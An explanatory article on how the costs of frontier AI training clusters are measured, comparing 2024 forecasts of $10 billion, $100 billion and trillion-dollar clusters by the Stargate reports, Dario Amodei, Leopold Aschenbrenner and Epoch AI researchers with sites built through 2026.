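# Projected and realized costs of frontier AI training clusters, 2024 to 2026

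## What a training cluster is and how its cost is counted

A training cluster is a set of AI chips networked closely enough to work together on one training run, the long calculation that turns data into an AI model. In 2024, several people close to the leading AI companies forecast that such clusters would soon cost $10 billion, then $100 billion, and eventually $1 trillion. By December 2026, enough of the sites existed to check the earlier dates in those forecasts. The check is difficult because people use "cluster" for things of very different sizes and use at least four different sums as its cost.

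Most of the chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which Nvidia designs and sells. Others are custom designs such as Google's TPUs. The chips sit in servers alongside ordinary processors, memory and storage, and the servers fill racks. Nvidia's standard rack, the NVL72, holds 72 GPUs. One network links the chips inside a rack, and a second links the racks to each other. Training depends on both networks because each chip handles part of the calculation and must keep exchanging results with the others. If either network is slow, expensive chips sit idle. The cluster also needs a building, a cooling plant, electrical transformers, backup generators and usually a substation.

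A site of this kind is usually called a campus, and it can hold several clusters. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI computing, defines an AI data center as one or more neighboring buildings, usually less than 10 km apart, that have a common hardware owner or operator and "may or may not be networked together". A company can also link campuses and spread a training run across them. Its fleet is all the AI chips it owns or rents, wherever they are, including those used only to answer users' questions.

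### Chips, watts and dollars

The number of chips is the most natural measure of a cluster's size, but the least reliable. One gigawatt of electricity can supply about 256,000 of Nvidia's newest GPUs, the Vera Rubin generation, or about 626,000 of Google's TPU v7 chips. These totals are based on rack counts that the research firm Bernstein published in October 2026. 东方财富网's *海外研选* (2026), a column on a Chinese financial portal, reported the counts in detail as 3,557 Nvidia racks of 72 chips or 9,783 Google systems of 64 chips. Product names can also make chip counts ambiguous. A count of "GB200s" could refer to GPUs or to Nvidia's GB200 "superchips", which contain two B200 GPUs each, so a rack of 72 GPUs holds only 36 superchips.

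To get round this, Epoch AI converts everything into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a site's computing speed. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

H100-equivalents = (number of chips × operations per second per chip) ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

A GPU's H100-equivalent count is its top speed on 8-bit numbers divided by the H100's, which is 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. As far as Epoch AI can tell, most frontier training runs use this 8-bit format. *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?* quotes an earlier Bernstein report that lists a Blackwell rack of 72 B200 GPUs at 720 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, or 10 × 10¹⁵ per GPU. However, Nvidia's data sheets normally assume "sparsity", a mode that doubles the chip's nominal speed by skipping zeros in the data and that training runs rarely use. Halving the B200's figure gives 5 × 10¹⁵, and dividing that by the H100's speed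 gives about 2.5, so a cluster of 100,000 B200s counts as roughly 250,000 H100-equivalents.

The H100-equivalent measures only peak arithmetic speed. It leaves out memory, networking and the share of time that software keeps the chips busy, so two clusters with the same number of H100-equivalents can differ a good deal in how much work they do. It is still the best unit for comparing chips of different years and makers, and it works at any scale. The world's stock of AI compute passed 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

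Companies now mostly describe the size of their clusters in watts. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* treats power as the most important fact about these sites because it is often the hardest input to get and determines where they are built. In August 2026, SiliconANGLE's *Five thoughts on Nvidia's quarter* argued that customers had switched from buying by the GPU to buying by the gigawatt. For comparison, New York City's electricity demand peaks at about 11 gigawatts.

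The trouble with watts is that a gigawatt can refer to several things. Epoch AI distinguishes four levels, each containing the one before:

- the GPUs alone
- the servers, which add processors, storage and the links inside each server
- all IT equipment, which adds the switches between servers and the machines that manage them
- the whole facility, which adds cooling, lighting and electrical losses

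Epoch AI's default assumption is that a facility's peak power demand is about 1.2 times its IT power if one of the biggest cloud companies ("hyperscalers") runs it, and about 1.4 times otherwise. The 99 sites in one Epoch AI count had a total of 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of facility power. At that ratio, a "one-gigawatt campus" with 1 GW of facility power has about 0.77 GW of computing equipment. Its average consumption is typically 60 to 80% of its capacity because of idle time and maintenance.

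The most famous forecasts were stated in dollars, the unit with the least direct evidence behind it. Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, shows how computing capacity, power and cost can grow at different rates. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the site at 199,000 H100-equivalents, 237 MW of IT power and $9.0 billion, and projects 904,000 H100-equivalents, 395 MW and $15.0 billion for the third quarter of 2028. Computing capacity would grow about four and a half times over, while power and cost would grow by two thirds, so a forecast stated in chips could come true there while one stated in dollars failed. Both dollar figures are the IT power multiplied by $38 million per megawatt, so they add no independent information.

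### Four sums that pass for the cost

The capital cost of a cluster is the up-front price of its chips, networking, buildings and power equipment. The term "$100 billion cluster" should refer to this cost.

The amortized cost of a training run is the share of the cluster's capital cost that falls to the weeks or months the run takes, plus energy. Epoch AI has modeled the yearly cost of a typical site with 1 GW of IT power, filled with GB200 servers. Each type of asset has a capital recovery factor, the fraction of its purchase price that the owner must earn back every year to cover wear and the cost of capital. The factor is 0.24 for servers and networking and 0.13 for buildings. Epoch AI puts computing equipment at $26 billion and construction at $12 billion, which gives yearly charges of about $6.2 billion and $1.6 billion. Electricity at 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour adds about $0.6 billion.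 Maintenance, taxes and smaller items bring Epoch AI's total to $8.5 billion a year.

A run that used the entire gigawatt for three months would then cost about $2.1 billion, roughly one eighteenth of the $38 billion the site cost to build. These figures depend heavily on how long the chips last. If the IT equipment is worth nothing after three years, the yearly cost rises to about $13 billion and the cost of the run to over $3 billion; with a seven-year life, they fall to $7 billion and under $2 billion. On any of these assumptions, a forecast of a $10 billion *training run* is much more ambitious than a forecast of a $10 billion *cluster*, and it is not always clear from quotations from 2024 which one the speaker meant.

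The third sum is the lifetime value of a lease or cloud contract. AI companies often rent their computing, and the headline figure is then the total of all payments over the term. It covers the owner's electricity, staff, interest and profit as well as the hardware. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, valued a gigawatt at $40 billion a year. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) checked that figure against builders' disclosures and found such prices on deals of three to six months. Contracts of five years or longer pay between a quarter and just under half as much. That is $10 billion to nearly $20 billion a year, or $50 billion to nearly $100 billion over five years, for a one-gigawatt site that may have cost under $40 billion to build.

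The last measure is a company's capital expenditure, its yearly spending on long-lived assets. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in August 2026 on NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that the five largest hyperscalers would together spend nearly $800 billion in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027. Capital expenditure greatly overstates what a company has put into any one cluster, because it covers ordinary cloud servers, land and, in Amazon's case, warehouses, and the AI share is spread across many sites. It can also omit computing that the company has promised to rent. Fortune (2026) cited a Moody's report that Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and Alphabet had some $662 billion of data center leases that had not yet begun and did not appear on their balance sheets.

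### What a gigawatt costs to build

Bernstein's October 2026 estimate, one of the most detailed public ones, is $39.5 billion for a gigawatt of facility power filled with Vera Rubin racks. The table follows the breakdown in 东方财富网. Its first three rows multiply Bernstein's prices per rack by the 3,557 racks that fit into a gigawatt.

| Part | Billion dollars per GW | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs with their built-in memory | 16.6 | 42% |
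| Networking | 4.2 | 11% |
| Other server parts (processors, ordinary memory, storage, cooling inside the rack) | 6.0 | 15% |
| Land and buildings | 4.5 | 11% |
| Power equipment | 3.2 | 8% |
| Cooling plant | 1.8 | 5% |
| Other mechanical and electrical work | 3.2 | 8% |
| Total | 39.5 | 100% |

About two thirds of the upfront cost goes into racks that will be out of date within five or six years, and a third into things that last longer. Electricity is a much smaller expense. Bernstein estimates that it would cost $1.3 billion a year even at a fairly high price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Depreciation would be $6.6 billion a year if the whole upfront cost were spread evenly over six years.

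Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion is almost identical to Bernstein's, but this is partly a coincidence, because Epoch AI counts per gigawatt of IT power and Bernstein per gigawatt of facility power. Per gigawatt of facility power, Epoch AI's figure is typically $30 billion, well below Bernstein's. Some of that gap comes from different chips, since Epoch AI's cost model uses the older GB200 servers, for which Bernstein's figure is $36.5 billion. Some comes from different assumptions about cooling and other overheads. Bernstein's GB200 figure is about $42 billion per gigawatt of IT power, using its own overhead factor of 1.15. For the same chips and the same measure of power, the two estimates therefore differ by only about a tenth.

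The choice of unit also accounts for nearly all of the fall in Epoch AI's estimate from $44 billion to $38 billion per gigawatt. Epoch AI used the $44 billion figure, of which $30 billion was hardware, when it launched its database of sites. That figure was per gigawatt of *server* power, the second of the four levels above, while the $38 billion is per gigawatt of IT power. Epoch AI takes IT power to be 1.14 times server power, so $44 billion per gigawatt of server power equals about $38.6 billion per gigawatt of IT power.

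Prices do change, though, and memory prices have changed most. In autumn 2025, Bernstein estimated $35 billion for GB200 racks, according to Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). By June 2026, 卜 reported, Bernstein's estimate had reached $40.5 billion for the Blackwell generation and $47.3 billion for Vera Rubin. Four months later, the Vera Rubin estimate was down to $39.5 billion. Bernstein had cut its price assumption for the fast memory attached to each GPU from $48 to $30.60 per gigabyte, assumed much less storage in each rack, and stopped counting some external storage as part of the rack. One firm's estimate for one type of rack fell by almost $8 billion in four months, so any single figure deserves limited trust.

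Nvidia's own number is far higher. On the August 2026 call, Huang said that the cost of a gigawatt of data center had risen from about $30 billion some five years earlier to $60 billion. He tied the rise to Nvidia's sales, which he and Kress put at about $18 billion per gigawatt for the Hopper generation (the H100's), $25 billion for Blackwell and $40 billion for Vera Rubin. These figures conflict with Epoch AI's view that chip cost per watt has stayed almost flat, which is its reason for applying one cost per watt to every site regardless of its chips. Bernstein's October figures fit better with Epoch AI's view. They rise by only 8% from GB200 to Vera Rubin, and all five systems that Bernstein priced, from Nvidia, AMD, Google and OpenAI, fall between $34.6 billion and $39.5 billion.

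Part of the explanation is that Nvidia calls its $40 billion figure a revenue opportunity, which assumes that a customer buys its full range, including processors, several kinds of networking and a separate type of chip for answering users quickly. Few customers will buy all of it. Huang also did not always use that figure, and SiliconANGLE quotes him as speaking of "$50 billion data centers" too. When Nvidia gave a range of $50–60 billion a year earlier, Bernstein took it to refer to later, more expensive generations of chips. Nvidia also has an interest in quoting a large number, but the difference in chip generations probably matters more.

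Vera Rubin production shipments began in August 2026. Kerravala (2026) says in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* that the ramp was the fastest in Nvidia's history, but most of the capacity running by the end of the year must predate it. For sites built up to December 2026, $30 billion to $40 billion per gigawatt of facility power therefore seems the right range, with Nvidia's $60 billion as an upper figure for the sites that come next. The choice of figure matters for the old forecasts, because $100 billion buys 2.6 GW of IT power at Epoch AI's $38 billion per gigawatt but 1.7 GW at Nvidia's $60 billion. A trillion dollars buys about 26 GW or 17 GW, respectively.

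### How outsiders measure a site

Companies disclose some of these numbers when it suits them. For the rest, the main public source is Epoch AI's Frontier Data Centers hub, a database of individual sites with their power, computing capacity and cost at successive dates. Epoch's researchers learn of a site from news, company statements or permits and then buy satellite pictures of it. Cooling units outside or on the roof, a row of backup generators, and a substation distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse. A series of pictures also shows when the land was cleared and the roofs went on.

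The cooling units matter most, because nearly all the electricity that goes into the chips comes out as heat. Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to fit a statistical model that estimates a unit's cooling capacity from the number and diameter of its fans. Multiplying that capacity by the number of units and dividing by an allowance for heat from other sources gives the IT power. At one building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each, and the model gave a total capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the same building listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to almost exactly the same capacity.

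Permits are the other main check. A data center with diesel generators normally needs an air quality permit, and the application states the number and size of the generators, sometimes with blueprints attached. The researchers then work out which chips the owner was buying about three months before the building opened, and use the power to calculate how many it holds. Finally, they multiply the power by a fixed price per watt to get the cost in dollars.

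In theory, a cooling unit's true capacity could be twice or half what Epoch AI's model gives. Where Epoch AI had another value for comparison, its estimates were 77% to 118% of that value. This comparison slightly overstates the model's accuracy, because the researchers had adjusted the model using the same reference data. Epoch AI judges more broadly that 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which is a better guide to their accuracy. For OpenAI's well-documented campus in Abilene, Texas, six sources of evidence gave estimates from 139 to 190 MW per building.

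Misidentifying the equipment causes larger errors. Epoch AI once mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 GW, which is impossible for a building that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, so the cooling model doesn't work on them. Coverage is also incomplete. On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database held 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

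Epoch AI's estimates are hard to check against those of SemiAnalysis, a research firm with its own satellite-based model, because SemiAnalysis sells that model to businesses and does not publish it, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out. Where the two can be compared, they sometimes disagree even on the order of events. The newsletter article *Data Centers 2026* notes that Epoch AI has Amazon's Indiana campus reaching a gigawatt first, while SemiAnalysis ranks it fourth.

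Satellite pictures don't show who is using the chips, or whether two neighboring buildings are being used for the same training run. The contracts that would identify the user are often secret. This gap matters more for judging forecasts than any error in the megawatt estimates, because a forecast of a training cluster is strictly about chips that work together, and outsiders can measure only the campus as a whole.

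### Scoring a forecast

A forecast about clusters can contain up to four claims, on dollars, chips, power and date, and each should be judged separately. Dollars are read as capital cost, unless the forecaster clearly meant the cost of a training run or a company's spending. If the only cost estimate is power multiplied by a constant, the dollar and power claims are checked against the same evidence, so being right on both counts as one success. Chips are counted in H100-equivalents. A forecast in gigawatts that doesn't specify the kind of power is best compared with facility power, which is the more generous reading.

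Only operational capacity counts as delivered. A site passes through three stages: announced, when the plans are public; energized, when it has power; and operational, when its chips are running. The first and last stages can be years apart, and many of the largest figures in the press are for capacity at the announced stage. Epoch AI dates each milestone to the earliest point when it expects a site to have reached it, so its dates tend to be early. A site that seems to have beaten a forecast by a month may therefore have missed it. Size estimates can be off by a factor of up to 1.4 in either direction, so a site estimated at 0.8 GW may still have met a forecast of 1 GW, but one estimated at 0.4 GW almost certainly has not.

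Each verdict also has to specify whether a single campus, several linked campuses, or a fleet met or missed the forecast. Spending on a fleet can pass $100 billion years before spending on any one campus does, so a forecaster who wrote "cluster" should get no credit for spending on a fleet.

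## The forecasts of 2024

The idea of a $100 billion cluster became public on 29 March 2024, when reporters revealed that Microsoft and OpenAI had been privately discussing plans for one. By the end of that year, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had forecast when clusters of that size or larger would be built. Researchers at Epoch AI and Stanford had also measured how fast training costs were rising. Some of these forecasts draw on knowledge of companies' purchasing plans, while others only extrapolate from past growth.

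### The Stargate plan of March 2024

The Information's *Microsoft and OpenAI Plot $100 Billion Stargate AI Supercomputer* (2024) described a planned supercomputer in the United States with millions of AI chips, which executives called Stargate. It cited three people who had taken part in the discussions. The price, as much as $100 billion, came from a person who had spoken to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and another who had seen some of Microsoft's first cost estimates. Neither company had publicly committed to that figure. Microsoft, which would probably have paid for the project, did not comment directly on the plan, according to a Reuters summary in BusinessLIVE, *Microsoft and OpenAI are working on a new AI supercomputer* (2024).

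Stargate was the last and largest of five phases, and in March 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI were partway through the third. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly planning $100 billion datacenter project* described the fourth as a smaller supercomputer that Microsoft would launch for OpenAI around 2026, possibly in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin. Kahn (2024), in *Is Microsoft's $100 billion 'Stargate' OpenAI supercomputer AI's 'Star Wars' moment?*, put the Wisconsin cluster's eventual cost at up to $10 billion, including chips. Stargate would start up in 2028. According to DCD's *Microsoft, OpenAI consider $100bn, 5GW Stargate AI data center*, it would then expand for two more years and might need 5 GW when complete.

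The plan included a cluster costing up to $10 billion around 2026, one costing up to $100 billion from 2028, and a site of up to 5 GW by 2030. The total cost could exceed $115 billion. Kahn pointed out that $100 billion was more than three times Microsoft's capital expenditure in 2023 and twice what the company was on pace to spend in 2024.

The plan's figures for money, power and chips do not fit together well. Spending $100 billion on 5 GW comes to $20 billion per gigawatt, while the sites built up to December 2026 cost $30 billion to $40 billion per gigawatt. The planned number of chips also looks high for the budget. In March 2024, Jensen Huang priced Nvidia's new B200 chip at $30,000 to $40,000. If half of the $100 billion had gone to chips, it would have bought between 1.25 million and 1.7 million of them.

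The $100 billion may have covered only the launch in 2028, not the later expansion. The planners may also have expected cheaper chips, since they wanted a machine that could use several suppliers' products, and Microsoft had announced its own chips in November 2023. The public accounts don't confirm either explanation. It seems safest to treat $100 billion as the projected cost at launch and 5 GW as a separate upper limit for 2030.

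Kahn reported that sceptics immediately replied that only human-level AI could justify spending that much. In January 2025, OpenAI reused the name Stargate for a separate venture with other partners, so that venture's sites are not evidence that the two companies carried out the original plan.

### Amodei on models and clusters

Amodei gave cost forecasts in at least five interviews between August 2023 and November 2024. Nearly all the forecasts were for the cost of training one model. He gave a date for a $100 billion cluster only in the last interview.

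In the August 2023 podcast episode *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, Dwarkesh Patel suggested that the leading models had cost about $100 million, and Amodei agreed with the order of magnitude. Amodei expected spending on the largest models to rise about a hundredfold but gave no date. He also said that networks of data centers were on their way to costing as much as aircraft carriers. *Improving AI* (Amodei and Midha, 2023), published that September, contains his first forecast with dates.

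Amodei explained what he was counting most clearly on The Ezra Klein Show, in *What if Dario Amodei Is Right About A.I.?* (2024), released on 12 April. According to the transcript in Neoskeptics' *KleinAmpdei Transcript Truncated*, he described the cost of a model as the number of chips multiplied by the time they run, priced at hourly rental rates, which gives the rental cost of a training run rather than the price of a cluster.

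Amodei gave his most aggressive dates two months later, in a podcast interview on 26 June, Norges Bank Investment Management's *Dario Amodei CEO of Anthropic* (2024). The last of the five is in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei* (November 2024).

| Date | Models at the time | Forecast | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | about $100 million | about 100 times more, no date | model |
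| 25 September 2023 | about $100 million, within a factor of 2 | about $1 billion in 2024; several billion, perhaps $10 billion, in 2025 | model |
| 12 April 2024 | about $100 million, within a factor of 2 or 3; close to $1 billion for those in training | $5 billion or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026 | model |
| 26 June 2024 | $100 million; about $1 billion for some in training | $10 billion or $100 billion in 2025, 2026 or maybe 2027 | model |
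| November 2024 | about $1 billion, within a factor of 3 | a few billion in 2025; perhaps above $10 billion in 2026 | model |
| November 2024 | | $100 billion, probably by 2027 | cluster |

Two other large figures in these transcripts come from the interviewers. Patel asked about "$10 billion training runs" two to three years away, and Klein asked whether $100 billion would follow $10 billion. Amodei accepted that costs would keep rising, but he gave no date for either figure in his replies.

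In November, Amodei switched from the cost of models to the cost of clusters partway through an answer. The "few billion" for 2025 and the "above 10 billion" for 2026 came right after a remark about what current models cost, while the $100 billion referred to clusters that companies had "ambitions" to build. It is easy to read the whole answer as being about data centers, and DCD's *Anthropic CEO* reported all three figures that way.

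The 2026 figure means very different things depending on whether $10 billion is the cost of a cluster or of a training run. At Epoch AI's $38 billion per gigawatt, a $10 billion cluster draws about a quarter of a gigawatt. A $10 billion training run needs much more, because at the prices of long contracts that sum rents a gigawatt for roughly six months to a year, or 2 to 4 GW for three months. Building 2 to 4 GW would cost about $76 billion to $152 billion, so a three-month run at that price in 2026 would already have needed something like the $100 billion cluster that Amodei expected a year later. Either he meant a much longer run, or he was including in the cost of a "model" everything a company spends on computing to develop one.

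He also changed his date for the $10 billion model. In September 2023, he thought a model might cost that much in 2025. In April 2024, he said 2025 or 2026, and in June he said that training on that scale could start in 2025. By November, he put the cost at "a few billion" in 2025 and $10 billion in 2026. His prediction of a $1 billion model in 2024 held by his own account, as he guessed that November that most of the leading companies were working at that scale.

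He was more confident in the November forecast than its "may" and "probably" suggest, since he followed it with "I think all of that actually will happen". He was speaking about the industry as a whole. Anthropic had raised a little over $8 billion in total by June 2024, less than the price of one of the training runs he was describing.

### Aschenbrenner's path to a trillion dollars

Aschenbrenner published the most detailed forecast in June 2024, in "Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster", chapter IIIa of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He started from the cluster that trained GPT-4 and projected the size of the world's largest training cluster at two-year intervals through 2030.

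| Year | Size relative to GPT-4's cluster | H100-equivalents | Cost | Power | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | ~10,000 | ~$500 million | ~10 MW | 10,000 average homes |
| ~2024 | 10 | ~100,000 | billions | ~100 MW | 100,000 homes |
| ~2026 | 100 | ~1 million | tens of billions | ~1 GW | Hoover Dam or a large nuclear reactor |
| ~2028 | 1,000 | ~10 million | hundreds of billions | ~10 GW | a small or medium US state |
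| ~2030 | 10,000 | ~100 million | over $1 trillion | ~100 GW | over 20% of US electricity production |

Every row of the table follows from one growth rate. Aschenbrenner had estimated that the computing used in the largest training runs was growing by half an order of magnitude (about 3.2 times) a year, or tenfold every two years. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, so each later row is strictly a forecast for August of its year. The 1 GW forecast for 2026 was close to the 946 MW of the largest site listed in Epoch AI's *Frontier data center power* for June 2026.

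He estimated the size of GPT-4's cluster from reports that OpenAI had used about 25,000 Nvidia A100s, the generation before the H100. Each H100 does the work of two or three A100s, so the cluster equaled roughly 10,000 H100s. He then estimated its cost in two ways. Renting 25,000 A100s at $1 an hour for two to three years would cost about $440 million to $660 million. Buying 10,000 H100s at $25,000 each would cost $250 million, and doubling that to pay for networking, buildings, power and upkeep gives $500 million.

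Aschenbrenner said explicitly that he meant the cost of the cluster. He called it a mistake to use the common $100 million figure for GPT-4, which covers only about three months' rent. He argued that nobody can rent one of the world's largest clusters for just three months, and that a company also needs the chips for experiments, failed runs and other models. His dollar column therefore shows capital cost plus some running costs.

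For later years, he assumed that a dollar would buy about 35% more computing each year. A hundred million H100-equivalents would cost $5 trillion at the 2024 price of some $50,000 each, including overheads. Six years of improvement at that rate would reduce the cost by a factor of about six, to roughly $0.8 trillion, which he rounded to a trillion. For power, he used 1 kW per H100-equivalent throughout, less than the 1.4 kW that SemiAnalysis had estimated for a real H100 with its share of cooling and other equipment.

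Under these two assumptions, cluster cost grows more slowly than power. The price of an H100-equivalent falls every year while its power use stays the same, so the cost per gigawatt also falls, from $50 billion in 2022 to around $10 billion in 2030. At Epoch AI's constant $38 billion per gigawatt, the 10 GW cluster of 2028 would cost $380 billion, which is consistent with the table's row for that year, but the 100 GW cluster of 2030 would cost $3.8 trillion. Aschenbrenner's forecast of a trillion-dollar cluster is therefore much easier to meet than his forecast of a 100 GW one.

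The chip column also has a weakness, because Aschenbrenner attributed all the growth in training compute to the size and speed of the cluster, when compute also depends on how long the run lasts. Training times have been growing by a factor of about 1.2 a year. If that continued, a cluster growing by a factor of 2.6 a year would have been enough to keep training compute on his trend, and the cluster of 2026 would have been about 50 times the size of GPT-4's instead of 100 times.

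He described the numbers as back-of-the-envelope calculations and attached no probabilities. He said a trillion dollars might buy about three times more computing than the table shows, and he expected any breakthrough in energy efficiency to produce bigger training runs at the same power. He wrote firmly that "we are headed to" trillion-dollar clusters, but more tentatively that the last step "seems on the table" and might take a national consortium. He also thought a cluster of about $100 billion or less would probably be enough for AI that matches people at most work. If so, companies might reach that point without building the clusters in the last row.

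### The argument from revenue, power and chips

Aschenbrenner forecast the largest cluster separately from total investment in AI, which he expected to double every year. He expected the largest cluster to grow faster, roughly tripling each year, because he thought the field would shrink to a few leading laboratories that would concentrate more of the world's chips in one place.

| Year | World AI investment that year | AI chips shipped, in H100-equivalents | Power, as a share of US electricity production | Share of TSMC's leading-edge capacity in 2024 |
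|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | ~$150 billion | 5–10 million | 1–2% | 5–10% |
| ~2026 | ~$500 billion | tens of millions | 5% | ~25% |
| ~2028 | ~$2 trillion | ~100 million | 20% | ~100% |
| ~2030 | ~$8 trillion | many hundreds of millions | 100% | 400% |

The starting figure of $150 billion was based mainly on Nvidia's data center sales, which were about to reach $25 billion a quarter, and on the rule of thumb that close to half of data center spending goes on things other than chips. As a check, Situational Awareness cited a forecast by AMD, another chip designer, of a $400 billion market for AI chips by 2027. That implied over $700 billion of total spending, not far below Aschenbrenner's own figure of $1 trillion for that year.

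Aschenbrenner believed that if a company could earn $100 billion a year from AI, the largest technology companies would be persuaded to invest hundreds of billions each. OpenAI's revenue had reportedly grown from an annual rate of $1 billion in August 2023 to $2 billion in February 2024, and doubling every six months would bring it to about $10 billion in early 2025. He suggested that a company such as Google or Microsoft could be earning $100 billion a year from AI by the middle of 2026. To show that this was conceivable, he supposed that a third of the 350 million paid subscribers to Microsoft Office bought an AI add-on for $100 a month, which would bring in $140 billion a year.

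This part of the case was weak because the growth rate came from two data points at one company. Aschenbrenner also conceded in a footnote that businesses might adopt the early models slowly because fitting them into existing work takes so much effort. His historical comparisons were better evidence that an economy can bear the cost. A trillion dollars a year would be about 3% of US GDP, while British investors put a total of 40% of one year's GDP into railways during the 1840s.

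He considered electricity the biggest physical obstacle. US generation had grown by barely 5% in a decade, a new nuclear plant takes about ten years to build, and long-term contracts already cover most existing supply. He proposed using natural gas. The Marcellus and Utica shale fields around Pennsylvania were producing 36 billion cubic feet a day, enough for just under 150 GW with simple generators or 250 GW with more efficient combined-cycle plants. He calculated that 1,200 new wells could supply the 100 GW cluster and that 40 rigs could drill them in under a year. The power stations would cost about $100 billion, a tenth of the cluster's price, and take about two years to build.

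The count of wells looks too low. At his figure of 0.01 billion cubic feet a day per well, 1,200 wells produce 12 billion cubic feet a day, a third of the two fields' output and enough to generate 50 to 83 GW. Correcting this would add months of drilling but would not change his conclusion that there was enough gas. He recognized that building the turbines would be harder than drilling, and that permits and companies' climate commitments were obstacles. He claimed that the United States could supply the power if it changed its rules, which is weaker than forecasting that it would.

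Aschenbrenner was less worried about chips. He expected the industry to ship 5 to 10 million H100-equivalents in 2024, almost enough for the 2028 cluster if one buyer took them all. TSMC could process about 400,000 advanced wafers a month. At about 35 H100s per wafer, that would make about 168 million chips a year, more than the 2030 cluster needed. But TSMC has other customers, and many companies want AI chips. Aschenbrenner expected the near-term shortages to be in high-bandwidth memory and in the advanced packaging that joins memory to processors. To meet total demand in 2030, TSMC would have to expand at least twice as fast as it had in the previous five years and build dozens of new factories at about $20 billion each.

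### What past growth implied

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) based their statistical estimates in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* on a database of 796 notable AI models. They kept the 276 models that came out between October 2015 and the end of 2023 and had training compute estimates, then selected 41 that had ranked among the ten most compute-intensive models at release. They combined this list with 142 historical prices for buying or renting 24 types of hardware.

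Their preferred measure is amortized cost. A chip loses value as better ones appear, and they set that loss at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, so that a chip keeps about 72% of its value after a year. The hardware cost of a training run is the value that its chips lose while it lasts:

hardware cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

The 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and 0.32 is 0.14 multiplied by the natural logarithm of 10. A chip worth $10,000 that works for three months adds about $800 to the cost of a run. The researchers then added 23% to the hardware cost to cover networking, and added the cost of electricity.

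The researchers found that amortized cost had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Costs estimated from rental prices were about twice as high but grew at almost the same rate, 2.5 times a year. Leaving out Google's TPUs, for which the researchers had to estimate production costs, raised the growth rate to about 3 times a year. The most expensive training run they knew of was GPT-4's, at $40 million. From that starting point, they projected that the costliest publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027. Applying the ends of their confidence interval to the same starting point gives a range of $0.6 billion to $2.3 billion.

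Cottier and colleagues also estimated that the hardware used to train GPT-4 had cost $800 million to buy, twenty times the amortized cost of the run, and that such purchase costs had grown by a factor of 2.5 a year. The trend in purchase costs is the one to compare with forecasts about clusters. The table extends both trends from GPT-4's release in March 2023.

| | $1 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion | $1 trillion |
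|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amortized cost of one training run | late 2026 | mid-2029 | early 2032 | late 2034 |
| Purchase cost of the hardware | mid-2023 | end of 2025 | mid-2028 | end of 2030 |

The dates are for a model's release, so the cluster would have to exist some months earlier. The purchase cost excludes buildings and power equipment, and including them would make each date in the second row about a further five months earlier. The uncertainty is much larger than either correction. Across the 90% interval for the growth rate, the hardware cost reaches $100 billion between mid-2027 and late 2029, and $1 trillion between late 2029 and late 2032.

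The cluster forecasts were close to the trend. The trend reaches $100 billion in 2028, when Microsoft and OpenAI planned to start up Stargate, and $1 trillion around the end of 2030, near Aschenbrenner's date. Amodei's $100 billion cluster in 2027 falls at the early edge of the range. Although these figures were shocking in 2024, they mostly required cluster costs to keep growing as they had since 2016.

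The forecasts of $10 billion *training runs* were above the trend. Cottier and colleagues noted that Amodei's figure of $1 billion for a run in 2024 was already ahead of it, and on amortized cost his figure was about five times the trend. The gap is smaller on rental prices, the measure Amodei used. GPT-4 then costs about $80 million and the trend gives about $400 million for the end of 2024, just within the factor of three that he allowed. But the trend gives only $2.6 billion for the end of 2026, when he thought models might cost over $10 billion, and it does not reach $10 billion until the middle of 2028.

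Epoch AI's August 2024 study on scaling to 2030 examined whether supplies of power and chips would let training compute keep growing about fourfold a year. As Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* later summarized, growth at that rate would lead to a training run of 3 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of the decade. GPT-4's training run is commonly estimated at about 10²⁵ operations, so the new run would be well over ten thousand times larger. Aschenbrenner's 2030 cluster was ten thousand times the size of GPT-4's, a similar increase.

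Limits on power and chips cap the size of a training run, but they don't determine whether anyone would pay for one that large. The cap also depends on who is buying. The later analysis estimated that a national project could complete the same run by the end of 2027, at a smaller yearly share of US GDP than NASA received during the Apollo program. Merging the country's AI computing under one organization would by itself bring the run forward by about a year.

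### Plans compared with trends

A plan and a trend are different kinds of claim, even when they give the same number for the same year. The Stargate report described one planned machine with a known customer and a likely owner, so the plan would fail if Microsoft dropped it, even if a rival built something larger. Aschenbrenner's rows describe the largest cluster anywhere, so any company could fulfil them.

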